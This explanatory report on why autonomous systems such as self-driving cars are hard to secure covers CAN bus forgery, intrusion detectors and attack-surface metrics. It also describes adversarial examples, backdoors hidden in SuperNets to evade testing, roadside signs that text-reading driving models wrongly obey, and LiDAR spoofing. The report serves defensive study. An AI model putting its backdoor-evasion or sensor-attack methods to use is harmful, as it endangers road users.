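# Why intelligent autonomous systems are hard to secure: attack surface, training data, response time and human understanding

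## The system to be defended and the four constraints

An intelligent autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides with learned models and acts with little or no human direction. The behaviour of a learned model comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples of such systems include self-driving cars, drones and many mobile robots. *Intelligent Autonomous Systems based on Data Analytics and Machine Learning* (Bhargava, 2018), a report for the US defence contractor Northrop Grumman, describes a drone that switches off its camera when the camera points into a private home.

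Securing such a machine is much like securing any networked computer, except that a wrong output moves a heavy object, often with nobody at the controls to correct it. Hamad and Steinhorst (2023) argue in *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* that a security problem in these systems may therefore immediately become a safety problem.

This report uses an autonomous car as its running example. The car has cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A learned perception model turns the readings into a list of nearby objects, and a planner chooses a path. Small computers called electronic control units then pass the resulting commands to the brakes and steering over a shared network called the CAN bus.

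### From a sensor reading to the brakes

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a van is stopped in its lane 50 metres ahead. A laser pulse that hits the van returns after 2 × 50 / (3 × 10⁸) seconds, about 333 nanoseconds, and the LiDAR converts that delay into a distance. The radar measures distance and closing speed, and the camera produces a grid of coloured pixels. None of these readings includes the category "van". Sensor fusion combines them, and the perception model then outputs a box with a class ("van"), a position and a speed.

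The planner works from that box. To stop ten metres short of the van, the car has 40 metres to brake, which requires a deceleration of v²/(2d) = 20²/(2 × 40) = 5 metres per second squared. A controller converts this figure into a brake request and puts it on the CAN bus, and the brake unit reads the request and applies pressure.

*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) describes the same chain of perception, planning and control, and stresses that planning and control cannot work properly without reliable perception. If a false signal erases the van from the LiDAR data and the fusion step accepts the gap, the planner will compute a smooth path straight through the van, and the car can crash even though every later stage works as designed.

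The last link in the chain, the Controller Area Network (CAN), is older than the rest. Bosch released the standard in 1986 to reduce wiring, and all vehicles contain it today, according to Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025) in *SoK*, a review of 150 papers on CAN security. The CAN bus is a pair of wires, and the voltage difference between them encodes each bit. Every unit on the bus receives every message, at up to one million bits per second, as *Phantom of the Masquerade* (2026) describes. A message, or frame, holds an identifier, a length code, up to eight bytes of content and a checksum that detects transmission errors.

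When two units start to send at the same moment, their identifiers determine which one continues. A 0 on the wires overrides a 1. If one unit sends the identifier 010 and another sends 011 (real identifiers are longer), the first two bits are the same, and at the third bit the unit that sent the 1 stops sending. The frame with the lower identifier therefore has priority and goes through undamaged.

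Nothing in the frame proves who sent it. Each identifier normally belongs to one control unit, but only by convention, and a forged frame with the right identifier and a correct checksum looks genuine to the brake unit. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, attribute this omission to the fact that engineers designed CAN for closed vehicles, where the bus could be trusted. Modern cars have diagnostic ports, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and cellular connections, any of which may give an attacker a way in.

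Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, sort the attacks that follow into three types. In a fabrication attack, the attacker adds forged messages while the genuine ones continue, so the brake unit would receive both "brake at 5" and "do not brake". A suspension attack silences a genuine sender. A masquerade attack silences the sender and then transmits forged messages in its place, under the same identifier and at the usual rate, so the brake unit would receive a steady stream of messages that are all false.

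Serag and colleagues don't think carmakers should just replace CAN, because most of the root causes are common to any single shared channel or to vehicles generally, and also apply to the newer networks they examined. They also think CAN is easier to secure than its reputation suggests.

### When one model does most of the work

Engineers can develop and inspect each module in the chain above separately. However, errors accumulate from one module to the next, according to *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026). Research has increasingly moved toward models that produce a driving path directly from sensor data. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) traces this development up to models that also process and produce text.

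NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 is an example with public code, and *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines its parts. The model receives 16 images (the four most recent from each of four cameras), a text prompt, and the car's own positions over the past 1.6 seconds. It returns a short written chain of reasoning and 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. For the stationary van, the text might give the blocked lane as the reason for slowing down, and the early accelerations would be around −5.

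A vision encoder converts the images into lists of numbers, and a language decoder writes the reasoning one token at a time. An action decoder then starts from a random sequence of accelerations and curvatures and refines it in ten passes. Each pass uses the internal memory that the language decoder built up while writing. Jeon and colleagues point out that there is no separate interface between the reasoning and action stages.

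Defenders lose a check in Alpamayo that the modular car allows. In the modular car, software can read the object list between perception and planning and compare "van at 50 metres" with the radar. At the same point, Alpamayo has only large arrays of numbers with no agreed meaning. Its written reasoning partly compensates, since *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes it as text that links the driving decision to its causes, and driving models without language offer no comparable way to inspect their reasoning. But the model under attack also produces this text, so the attack may corrupt it too.

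A second loss is information about the model's confidence. The later Alpamayo 1.5 can produce several candidate paths for one scene, but *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) notes that the released model gives no score, likelihood or confidence for ranking them. A monitor designed to react to the model's uncertainty would have to estimate it from outside, for instance from how far the sampled paths diverge.

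Some of the old chain remains. A controller still has to translate −5 into a brake request, which in the example car still crosses the CAN bus. The car could also keep its LiDAR and radar to cross-check a model that uses only cameras.

### What an intrusion detector takes in and gives out

An intrusion detector is software that watches a system's data and raises an alarm when it finds signs of attack. It begins by reducing the raw data to features, a handful of numbers that might separate an attack from normal operation. For CAN traffic, *CANMentor* (2026) names identifiers, contents, timestamps and the gaps between successive messages. A function then converts the features into a score, and the detector compares the score with a threshold. Tsai and colleagues write this as

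$$D(s) = \begin{cases} \text{Abnormal} & \text{if } f(s, M) > T \\ \text{Normal} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *s* is the observation, *M* is a stored model of normal behaviour, *f* gives a degree of abnormality between 0 and 1, and *T* is the threshold.

Suppose the brake request normally appears every 10 milliseconds. A simple detector could store that figure as *M*, measure the gap *g* since the previous brake request, and use |*g* − 10| / 10 as the score, capped at 1. A genuine message after 10.3 milliseconds scores 0.03. A forged one that arrives 2 milliseconds after a genuine one scores 0.8, which sets off the alarm if *T* is 0.3. A masquerade attack sends its forged messages at the usual rate, so it scores close to zero and passes. To catch it, a detector has to examine the contents of the messages, and perhaps compare the brake request with the car's speed and the planner's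 output. Koltai and colleagues call detectors like the first one flow-based and those that read contents payload-based.

Message contents are hard to work with because manufacturers usually keep secret the files that specify which bits carry which quantity. Outside researchers must either infer the layout from recorded traffic or feed the raw bytes to a model.

Detectors also differ in how they recognise attacks. A signature-based detector looks for matches to stored patterns of known attacks. It takes little compute, but it struggles with attacks nobody has recorded, and somebody has to keep the patterns up to date. An anomaly detector learns normal behaviour and flags departures from it, so it can catch new attacks. However, Tsai and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model of normal behaviour produces many false alarms or many misses. Classifiers learn from labelled examples of normal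 and malicious traffic. They generalise somewhat beyond exact patterns, but they still depend on the attacks somebody collected, so they are more like signature-based detectors than their design suggests.

Two rates measure how well any of these works. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal events that it wrongly flags. Hossain and Moriano trained several classifiers on ROAD, a set of recordings from a real passenger car that *A Comprehensive Guide to CAN IDS Data* (2020) introduced, and tested them on 14,899 attack frames and 450,554 normal ones. Each classifier judged one frame at a time from its eight content bytes. Two of the results, with the rates worked out from their counts:

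| Detector | Attack frames flagged | Attack frames missed | Normal frames flagged | Normal frames passed | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 13,231 | 1,668 | 941 | 449,613 | 88.8% | 0.21% |
| Neural network | 11,118 | 3,781 | 384 | 450,170 | 74.6% | 0.09% |

The neural network raises fewer than half as many false alarms but misses more than twice as many attacks. Which detector is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Changing a single detector's threshold also reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. Normal frames make up 96.8% of the test, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 96.8% accurate.

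Even a low false-alarm rate can produce too many alarms. If the car's bus carried 1,000 frames a second, the decision tree would raise about two false alarms every second in ordinary driving. A usable detector would have to combine evidence from many frames before alerting anyone, which takes time.

### Where the four constraints come from

The four-part diagnosis comes from a collaboration between Purdue University and Northrop Grumman. *Securing Intelligent Autonomous Systems Through Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper by Mani, Bhargava and colleagues (copyright 2020), lists seven "constraints, barriers and challenges". The first four are poorly understood attack surfaces (the places where an attacker can influence a system or draw information from it), the availability and biases of training data, processing latency, and human understanding of AI results. The other three are AI countermeasures,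 human-machine disparity and measurement of effects. The paper does not define or rank any of the seven, but the first four are recognisable limits on what a defender can know or do in time. The other three read more like headings for research tasks.

The list appears word for word in an earlier proposal to Northrop Grumman for $160,000 in funding, *Secure Intelligent Autonomous Systems with Cyber Attribution* (Bhargava, 2018). CEUR-WS, an online series of conference proceedings, later published the five-page paper.

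Mani and colleagues mostly propose a way to recognise malicious programs on the machine's own computers. Their main method profiles a program by the order in which it executes instructions. A recurrent neural network, a type of model that keeps a memory of earlier steps in a sequence, learns which instructions tend to follow which. At each step it produces a set of the most likely next instructions. If the instruction the program executes is in the set, the sequence counts as benign, and otherwise as malicious. For example, if the set contains "compare", "jump" and "load", any other instruction triggers the detector. The size of the set acts as the detection threshold, with a larger set giving fewer false alarms but more misses. The rule also treats unusual behaviour as malicious, which is a considerable assumption for a machine that will sometimes run rarely used emergency code.

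The second method needs less computation. The software samples a memory address once every million instructions, ranks the addresses by frequency, and extracts the instructions and bytes from the top 10 percent. From these it computes features such as short runs of instructions and the fixed constants used in encryption routines, which can reveal ransomware because it has to encrypt data. Three standard lightweight models (random forests, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour matching) then classify the program. The wider design also includes a filter for poisoned training data.

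The paper describes a design and gives no measurements of its detection rate, false-alarm rate or running time. Its conclusion that the lighter models need less computation is plausible but not supported by figures. The 2018 proposal included plans for experiments to measure true and false positive rates, and Bhargava's November 2018 report lists the prototype of the deep-learning anomaly detector as "in progress". The methods are also narrow in scope. A false LiDAR echo passes through more or less the same instructions as a true one, so neither method would be likely to detect that the van had vanished.

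The diagnosis therefore rests on its authors' experience, not on their detector's performance. Hamad and Steinhorst, at the Technical University of Munich, independently arrived at a longer list that includes the scarcity of attack data, the need to respond in near real time and the explainability of learned models. They address attack surfaces indirectly, observing that designers assess risks before a system goes into service and cannot account for attacks that appear afterwards. Their list also consists of expert judgements, so the agreement shows that the four constraints are widely felt, but experiments are needed to measure the size of each one.

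For the car behind the stationary van, a poorly understood attack surface means that nobody can list every point where an attacker might interfere, from the LiDAR's light receiver to the identifier on the brake request. Because training data is scarce and biased, the car's detector learns from few attacks on few vehicles; *Alleviating Attack Data Scarcity* (2025) describes how the truck maker Scania implemented its own attacks to help fill the gap. Because of processing latency, the car travels two metres for every tenth of a second that passes before the alarm. Limited human understanding means that a message such as "abnormality 0.8 on the brake identifier" may reach a passenger or remote operator who does not know whether to take the wheel, stop the car or ignore it.

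## Why the attack surface of a learned system is hard to count

People can count the attack surface of ordinary software, at least roughly. In 2003, Michael Howard of Microsoft proposed listing the features of Windows that attackers had often used, such as open network ports, giving each one a weight, and adding up the weights. The totals agreed with existing beliefs about which versions of Windows were safer. But the list and the weights depended on expert knowledge of Windows and its history, so the method was hard to apply to anything else. In *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007) replaced the expert's list with a definition.

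### Counting the ways into a mail server

To attack a program, someone has to send data into it or get data out of it. A program consists of methods, which are named pieces of code. A method that receives data from outside is an entry point, and one that sends data out is an exit point. A method also counts as an entry point if it receives outside data indirectly, as when a login method passes a password to a checking method. Attackers reach the methods through channels, such as network connections. They can also leave something for the program to pick up in a shared data item, such as a file that both can use. Under this definition, the attack surface is the set of all entry points, exit points, channels and shared data items.

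Manadhata and colleagues prove that if one program's surface contains everything in another's and more, then, other things being equal, every potential attack on the smaller one is also a potential attack on the larger. Most pairs of real programs don't nest like that, so comparing them takes numbers. A plain count would treat a status page like a method that can rewrite the whole machine. The metric therefore weights each item by its damage potential *d* divided by the attacker's effort *e*. For a method, *d* reflects the privilege it runs with, because an attacker who takes over the method gains that privilege, and *e* reflects the access rights an attacker needs in order to call it. The result is three sums, over methods *M*, channels *C* and data items *I*:

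$$\left\langle \sum_{m \in M} \frac{d_m}{e_m},\ \sum_{c \in C} \frac{d_c}{e_c},\ \sum_{i \in I} \frac{d_i}{e_i} \right\rangle$$

Suppose the example car runs a small program that reports to its owner's phone. The weights here come from *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007). A status method runs with an ordinary user's privilege (3) and needs no login (1), so it contributes 3/1 = 3. An update method runs with root privilege, meaning full control of the machine (5), but only administrators can call it (4), so it contributes 5/4 = 1.25. One network connection is open to everyone and contributes 1. Anyone can read the settings file (1/1) but only root can change it (1/5), so it contributes 1.2. The attack surface is ⟨4.25, 1, 1.2⟩, for methods, connections and data respectively. If a developer removed the administrator check from the update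 method by mistake, the first total would rise to 8, even if nobody had found a bug in the method.

The same paper measures two email servers, Courier and Cyrus, and two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. Each has between 26,000 and 34,000 lines of code.

| Program | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |
| ProFTPD | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
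| Wu-FTPD | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

Neither email server wins outright. Cyrus is less exposed through its methods and files, but it opens an extra port so that users can edit their mail filters. An administrator has to decide which worry matters more. (The terms printed for Courier's methods, 56 × 5/1 + 31 × 5/3 + 142 × 3/3, actually add up to about 474, and the published counts for ProFTPD give 322. Neither correction changes a ranking.)

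The choice of weights can change a ranking, though. When Manadhata and colleagues set successive privilege levels 2 points apart and successive access levels 17 apart, ProFTPD scored 349.7 on methods and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With privilege levels 17 apart and access levels 6 apart, ProFTPD scored 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1,672.1. They recommend medium gaps for privilege so that neither factor dominates the other, but choosing the gaps is still a matter of judgement.

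A proper risk estimate would also multiply each ratio by the probability that the method contains an exploitable flaw. Nobody can estimate those probabilities well, so Manadhata and colleagues set them all to 1. The metric therefore measures exposure regardless of code quality. It also omits side channels, which leak information through physical effects such as timing. A survey of 20 Linux administrators and an analysis of 110 Microsoft security bulletins broadly supported the choice of factors, but the team did not check the final scores against real attacks.

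Adding up ratios also has a known weakness. A program with 1,000 entry points of ratio 1 scores worse than a program with a single entry point of ratio 999, although most people would rather defend the first. Manadhata and colleagues reply that similar programs rarely differ so much. *MATRA* (2026), a method for AI agents, addresses the problem by reporting the easiest single attack path alongside the total. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), also about an AI agent, gives a formula that again includes the probability of a successful attack, which somebody has to measure for each interface and for an attacker of stated ability.

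People often use the term "attack surface" without saying what they would count. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 papers, articles and reports containing the phrase and found that 459 of them (71 percent) neither defined it nor cited a definition. Another 48 gave definitions of their own. The paper sorts the 19 definitions that other works had cited into six themes, and the themes conflict. Under one theme, the attack surface is the set of vulnerabilities that users can reach, so a program without vulnerabilities has no attack surface. Manadhata's metric would give the same program a positive score because the program still takes in data. Under another theme, the attack surface is the set of defences, such as firewalls. A claim that some change "halves the attack surface" therefore means little unless the writer specifies a definition.

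### A permitted input can be the attack

Including the car's perception model in the count adds only a few points, for a method that reads camera frames, a connection to the camera and a file of learned parameters. The metric weights a method by who can call it and with what privilege, but the danger with a perception model lies in the content of an input that anyone is allowed to supply. A frame showing a van with an odd pattern on its back doors could mislead the model even though it is a correctly formatted image from the right camera.

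Programmers can handle a huge number of possible inputs when one rule covers them all. A network message of 1,000 bytes can take about 10^2,408 values, but a rule such as "reject any brake request above 10" applies to every one. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for recognizing vans in images. No specification defines which grids of pixel values show a van, and therefore which of the model's outputs are errors. The training examples are the closest thing to a specification, but they don't establish the correct label for any image outside the set.

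An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a learned model gives a wrong output. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write the attacker's task as a constrained optimisation:

$$\min_{x' \in \mathcal{S}} \|x - x'\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_i f_i(x') \neq \arg\max_i f_i(x)$$

Here *x* is the original image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, *x′* is the altered image, and *S* is the set of images the attacker may use. The model gives each class *i* a score *f<sub>i</sub>*, and arg max picks the class with the highest score. The norm ‖·‖<sub>p</sub> measures the size of the change. For *p* = 2 it is the straight-line distance, and for *p* = ∞ it is the largest change to any single number. The attacker looks for the smallest change that moves the top score from "van" to another class. The search usually uses gradients,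 which are also used to train the model.

An attacker can alter a single picture of a van in far more ways than a computer could test. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image models, contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If the attacker can change each value by up to 8 in either direction, which people barely notice, each has about 17 possible settings. That gives about 17^150,528 variants, or roughly 10^185,000. A machine testing a billion variants a second would cover about 3 × 10^18 in a hundred years.

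### What a robustness certificate proves

A proof can sometimes cover cases that testing cannot. A robustness certificate guarantees that the model will give the same answer for every image within a stated distance of *x*. It replaces the missing specification with a weaker one, that images near *x* should get the same class as *x*.

One family of methods passes a range of values through each layer of the network and checks whether the top class could change. The computation required grows quickly with the size of the model, and accuracy falls. In *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of such methods, TAPS correctly classified about 50 percent of the tiny photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection and certified about 35 percent of the collection against changes of 8 steps.

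Randomised smoothing works with much larger models. Software makes many noisy copies of the image, the model classifies each copy, and the majority wins. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, state the guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability *q* above one half, then no change shorter than

$$r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(q)$$

can alter the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and *r* is a straight-line distance. With σ = 0.5 and "van" winning 99 percent of the time, *r* is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Since software can only try a limited number of copies, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. More noise allows a longer radius but makes images harder to classify. Sun and colleagues soften the trade-off by letting a second smoothed model pick the noise level for each image, at the price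 of 60 percent more computation. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they report gains at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

A certified radius of 1 is small. It covers changing one colour value of one pixel from zero to full brightness. Changing every value by the same small amount δ gives a change of length δ√*d*, where *d* is the number of values. For the 224-pixel image √*d* is about 388, so a radius of 1 covers a uniform change of 1/388, or two thirds of one step out of 255. Covering 8 steps everywhere would need a radius of about 12. Turning a black patch of 10 by 10 pixels white is a change of length 17. Cullen and colleagues prove the general version of this mismatch between norms. They also consider such certificates unlikely to cover rotations and shifts, and a van shifts and grows in every frame as the car approaches it.

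A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. A model that answered "clear road" to every image would be certified every time. If an attacker has already made the van disappear, the certificate may protect the wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues suspect that today's certificates provide more "security theater" than security, because an attacker who can read them learns where adversarial examples cannot be and can search elsewhere. A certificate is still better than no guarantee, since it rules out a family of inputs that no amount of testing could, but that family is far smaller than the range of changes a person can make to the back of a van.

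### Whatever the sensors can observe becomes a channel

Manadhata and colleagues found the channels of the email servers by running them and noting which connections they opened. Courier opened three and Cyrus four, and a developer can close one to reduce the number. The inputs to the car's camera can't be listed this way, because light from any surface in view reaches the perception model, whether it comes from a road sign, an advertisement or a sticker. Closing that channel would leave the car unable to see. The metric's measure of effort also fails here, because it depends on the access rights an attacker must first obtain, and anyone can stand beside a road without obtaining any.

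The set of channels also depends on the model. Suppose the carmaker replaces an object detector with a model that can read and act on text. The camera, methods and files stay the same, so all three sums do too. But words painted on a lorry, which the old model processed only as texture, can now influence the car's plans.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and vehicles built on large pretrained models, distinguishes two kinds of attack that look alike from outside. An attacker may corrupt the signal itself, for example by shining light at the camera, so that the readings are false. Or the attacker may put up a real sign, which the car reads correctly and wrongly obeys. In the second case the sensors work, and the error is to treat something in the surroundings as an instruction. Better perception helps against false readings,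 but it would only make the car read the hostile sign more reliably. A defence against the sign has to track where a piece of information came from and what it is allowed to change.

### The making of the model is an entry point

In a poisoning attack, an attacker tampers with the training data or the training process so that the model learns something wrong. A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model while it is being built that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *BadNets* (2017), an early demonstration, included a backdoored detector for US traffic signs in images from a car-mounted camera. The backdoor required no change to the network's architecture.

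Manadhata's metric treats a trained model as a data item. If only root can change the file, it contributes 1/5, regardless of who trained the model and on what data. But an attacker could have planted a backdoor during training, perhaps on another company's computers, and monitoring the car's software will not reveal it. Ordinary testing may not reveal it either, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a good backdoor leaves performance on normal inputs intact.

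Defenders can probe a finished model for backdoors, but *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can make that probing take far more computation. The attack targets SuperNets, large networks that each contain up to 10^19 smaller subnetworks with shared parameters. A car could use a slow, accurate subnetwork when it drives slowly through a storm, and a fast, less accurate one at higher speed in sunshine. Training a SuperNet can take more than a thousand hours of graphics processor time, so companies often start from one that somebody else has trained, which an attacker could supply.

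Shared parameters at first seem to help the defender. The team trained a SuperNet on the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset to about 96 percent accuracy, then poisoned it in the ordinary way, adding a black square as the trigger to a tenth of the images. Practically every subnetwork picked up the backdoor, so testing almost any one of them would have exposed it. Even when the team trained only a single chosen subnetwork further on poisoned data, the backdoor had success rates above 50 percent in many others.

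VillainNet adds a training penalty that discourages the hidden behaviour in other subnetworks, and the penalty grows with their distance from the chosen one. Distance can mean a difference in structure, amount of computation or shared parameters. In the same traffic-sign experiment, the trigger worked more than 90 percent of the time in the chosen subnetwork and about as often as random guessing in the rest, while normal accuracy stayed near 96 percent. Across all the experiments, the attack succeeded about 99 percent of the time in its target subnetwork.

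Oygenblik and colleagues estimate that a defender would need to test 66 subnetworks on average, and up to 250 for the most selective attacks. Testing 66 subnetworks takes roughly 66 times as much computation as checking one model. If a share φ of the subnetworks clearly shows the backdoor, a defender who tests them at random needs 1/φ tests on average to find one that does. With ordinary poisoning, φ was 0.994, so one test was nearly always enough. With the most selective version of VillainNet, φ was 0.004, which gives the figure of 250 tests.

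A defender who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists needs more tests than these averages suggest. To be 95 percent sure of hitting at least one revealing subnetwork, the defender needs *n* tests, where (1 − φ)^*n* = 0.05. That is 197 tests at φ = 1/66 and 748 at φ = 0.004. The estimate also counts a subnetwork as detectable based on its response to the actual trigger, which a real defender would have to discover.

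Random picking is a poor strategy for a carmaker, however. The car will never use most of the 10^19 subnetworks, and the carmaker controls the code that chooses among them. If that code can select only 20, testing those 20 would catch any backdoor that could activate on the road, provided the detection technique works on each. A backdoor in a subnetwork that the car never selects does nothing, so an attacker aiming at storm driving has to know the selection rules. The 99 percent figure comes from laboratory tests of a classifier on images from two standard collections, with no vehicle involved.

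### Classifying attacks by where they enter

Even when entry points are hard to count, a defender can sort them. Liu and colleagues propose classifying each attack by the first trust boundary it compromises, meaning the first point at which false information passes into a part of the system that will rely on it. They record the technique, the path of the damage through the system, and the final effect separately. For example, a backdoor triggered by a sticker belongs to the model supply chain because the attacker got in there, even though the trigger arrives through the camera and the harm appears in the steering. Sorting by technique or effect would group together all attacks that use stickers or all that cause crashes, even if the attackers got in at different points.

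The scheme has twelve attack surfaces. The table's examples apply them to the car, and the counts come from the survey's 58 attack records and 61 defence records up to 15 August 2026.

| Attack surface | Example for the car | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, data and supply chain | Poisoned training images | 16 | 12 |
| User instructions | A malicious spoken command | 15 | 8 |
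| Context and memory | A false entry in stored notes | 2 | 2 |
| Meaningful objects in the surroundings | A planted sign, correctly read | 10 | 5 |
| Perception and sensors | A false LiDAR echo | 29 | 20 |
| World state and localisation | A forged position for the van | 4 | 8 |
| Internal reasoning | Tampering with hidden representations | 12 | 10 |
| Task planning | A changed destination | 17 | 22 |
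| Action and tool interfaces | Altered acceleration values | 29 | 46 |
| Middleware, networks and outside services | A forged message between computers | 6 | 2 |
| Communication between robots | A false report from another car | 4 | 4 |
| Execution and availability | A forced stop | 5 | 18 |

The twelve are categories, so they don't give a count of possible attacks. "Perception and sensors" alone includes all 10^185,000 variants of the van picture. The categories do give a defender a list of places to put checks and a way to notice which places have none.

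The published counts don't quite follow the first-boundary rule, because a record counts towards every surface the attack involves. The 58 attack records carry 149 labels. RoboPAIR, a program that searches for prompts that make robots misbehave, appears under user instructions, planning and actions. The 29 attacks under action interfaces therefore include many that entered through another surface. The low counts are easier to interpret, since even this generous labelling found few records. Context and memory has two attack records and two defence records, communication between robots has four of each, and middleware and networks has six attacks and two defences.

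Of the 61 defences, 46 cover action interfaces, late in the chain. Liu and colleagues read this as a sensible preference for a last barrier when nobody can fully trust the model. But a monitor there may catch a dangerous action and still miss a false memory or a forged position for the van. World state has twice as many defences as attacks, mostly because safety checks use it as an input and few researchers have studied how an attacker might falsify it.

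Liu and colleagues warn that paper counts measure research attention, not risk. Work on images and actions is plentiful partly because researchers can easily build benchmarks for it. A forged brake request on the CAN bus would probably fall under middleware and networks, one of the emptiest rows in the table, yet Serag and colleagues review 150 papers on CAN security alone. The row is nearly empty because the survey concentrates on robots with large pretrained models.

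## Attacks through sensors, sensor fusion and text in the surroundings

Researchers have studied the sensors of autonomous systems as heavily as any other part, and they still find new attacks. This section starts with LiDAR because one physical fact explains most of the attacks on it.

### A false echo becomes a false object

A LiDAR sensor calculates distance from the delay *t* between a laser pulse and its echo, using *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. An echo from 10 metres away arrives after about 67 nanoseconds. The receiver listens for a limited time after each pulse, about 667 nanoseconds in the Velodyne VLP-16, a sensor common in these experiments, which corresponds to 100 metres. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* that the receiver cannot distinguish a genuine echo from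 any other light during that time. If somebody else's laser pulse reaches the receiver 67 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, the sensor records a point 10 metres ahead, even if the road is empty.

Adding a few false points to a LiDAR scan doesn't necessarily make a car's software detect an obstacle. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried the existing spoofing methods against Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They varied the shape and angle of the false points, but none of the patterns produced an obstacle. Their equipment could only cover about 8 degrees of the sensor's horizontal view, which was probably too little to resemble a nearby car. They then used their knowledge of Apollo's neural network to search for patterns that would fool it. Ordinary optimisation succeeded about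 30 percent of the time, and adding a broad sampling step to keep the search from getting stuck raised this to about 75 percent.

Attackers soon needed less knowledge. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that exploits how few points a car returns when another car mostly hides it. Detectors learn to accept these few points as a car, and they also do so on open road, where nothing would be hiding it.

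Apollo drops points that lie off the road, divides the surrounding area into a grid of 512 by 512 cells, and computes eight numbers for each cell, such as the number of points and the height of the highest one. A neural network gives each cell a probability of belonging to an obstacle. Apollo joins the cells that score above 0.5 into clusters, draws boxes around them and tracks the boxes from frame to frame. The planner cannot distinguish a ghost produced this way from a real car. If the example car is travelling at 20 metres per second and a ghost appears 10 metres ahead, stopping in time would take a deceleration of 20² / (2 × 10) = 20 metres per second squared, about twice what ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. The car would brake as hard as it could, and the car behind might hit it.

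Cao and colleagues produced this emergency braking in Apollo's simulator with recorded driving data. They also kept a simulated car waiting at a traffic light indefinitely. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) reports a case study on Apollo in which the speed fell from 43 km/h to zero in one second. Most cars cannot reach that deceleration, about 12 metres per second squared, so the figure probably describes the software's behaviour and not a physical stop.

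### Erasing a real object

Spoofing can also hide the van from the sensor. In a high-frequency removal attack, a laser fires pulses at the receiver at a much higher rate than the sensor's own. The false pulses mask the true echo, and the sensor records more or less random points where the van should be. The attacker does not need to know where the sensor is pointing at each moment, so the attack also works on newer sensors that randomise their timing.

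Earlier researchers showed LiDAR spoofing attacks only at short range, on stationary or very slow targets. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) lists eight earlier physical studies, in which the fastest target moved at 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that tracks an approaching LiDAR, and used it to try to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. They tested it on a private road at speeds up to 60 km/h and from up to 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, the attack succeeded at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian, which is the braking distance at that speed even if the car reacts instantly. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres.

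The evidence is weaker for one of the newer sensors, a Hesai AT128. Sato and colleagues report 100 percent attack success beyond 40 metres at 60 km/h, but only 50 percent between 20 and 30 metres. In that nearer range, the detector found the pedestrian only 49 percent of the time without an attack, so it is hard to tell how much the attack contributed.

The same team then attacked a vehicle that was driving itself with Autoware, another open-source system. The vehicle normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but under the removal attack it drove into the car at 5 km/h. In a separate test, the team injected a ghost wall while the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h, and it stopped and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. Both speeds are low, and the vehicle relied on LiDAR to detect obstacles. Its detector grouped nearby points by distance and did not use a neural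 network, so the weakness lies in the measurement, and a better-trained model would not necessarily remove it.

LiDAR also helps a car work out its own position by matching the points it records to a stored map. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in all three localisation algorithms they tested on real vehicles. That is wider than a typical lane, so a car could detect the van and still be wrong about its own lane. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes a version of the attack that works regardless of the shape of the surroundings, though it requires a known scanning pattern and may fail against sensors with random timing.

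### What the sensor can check

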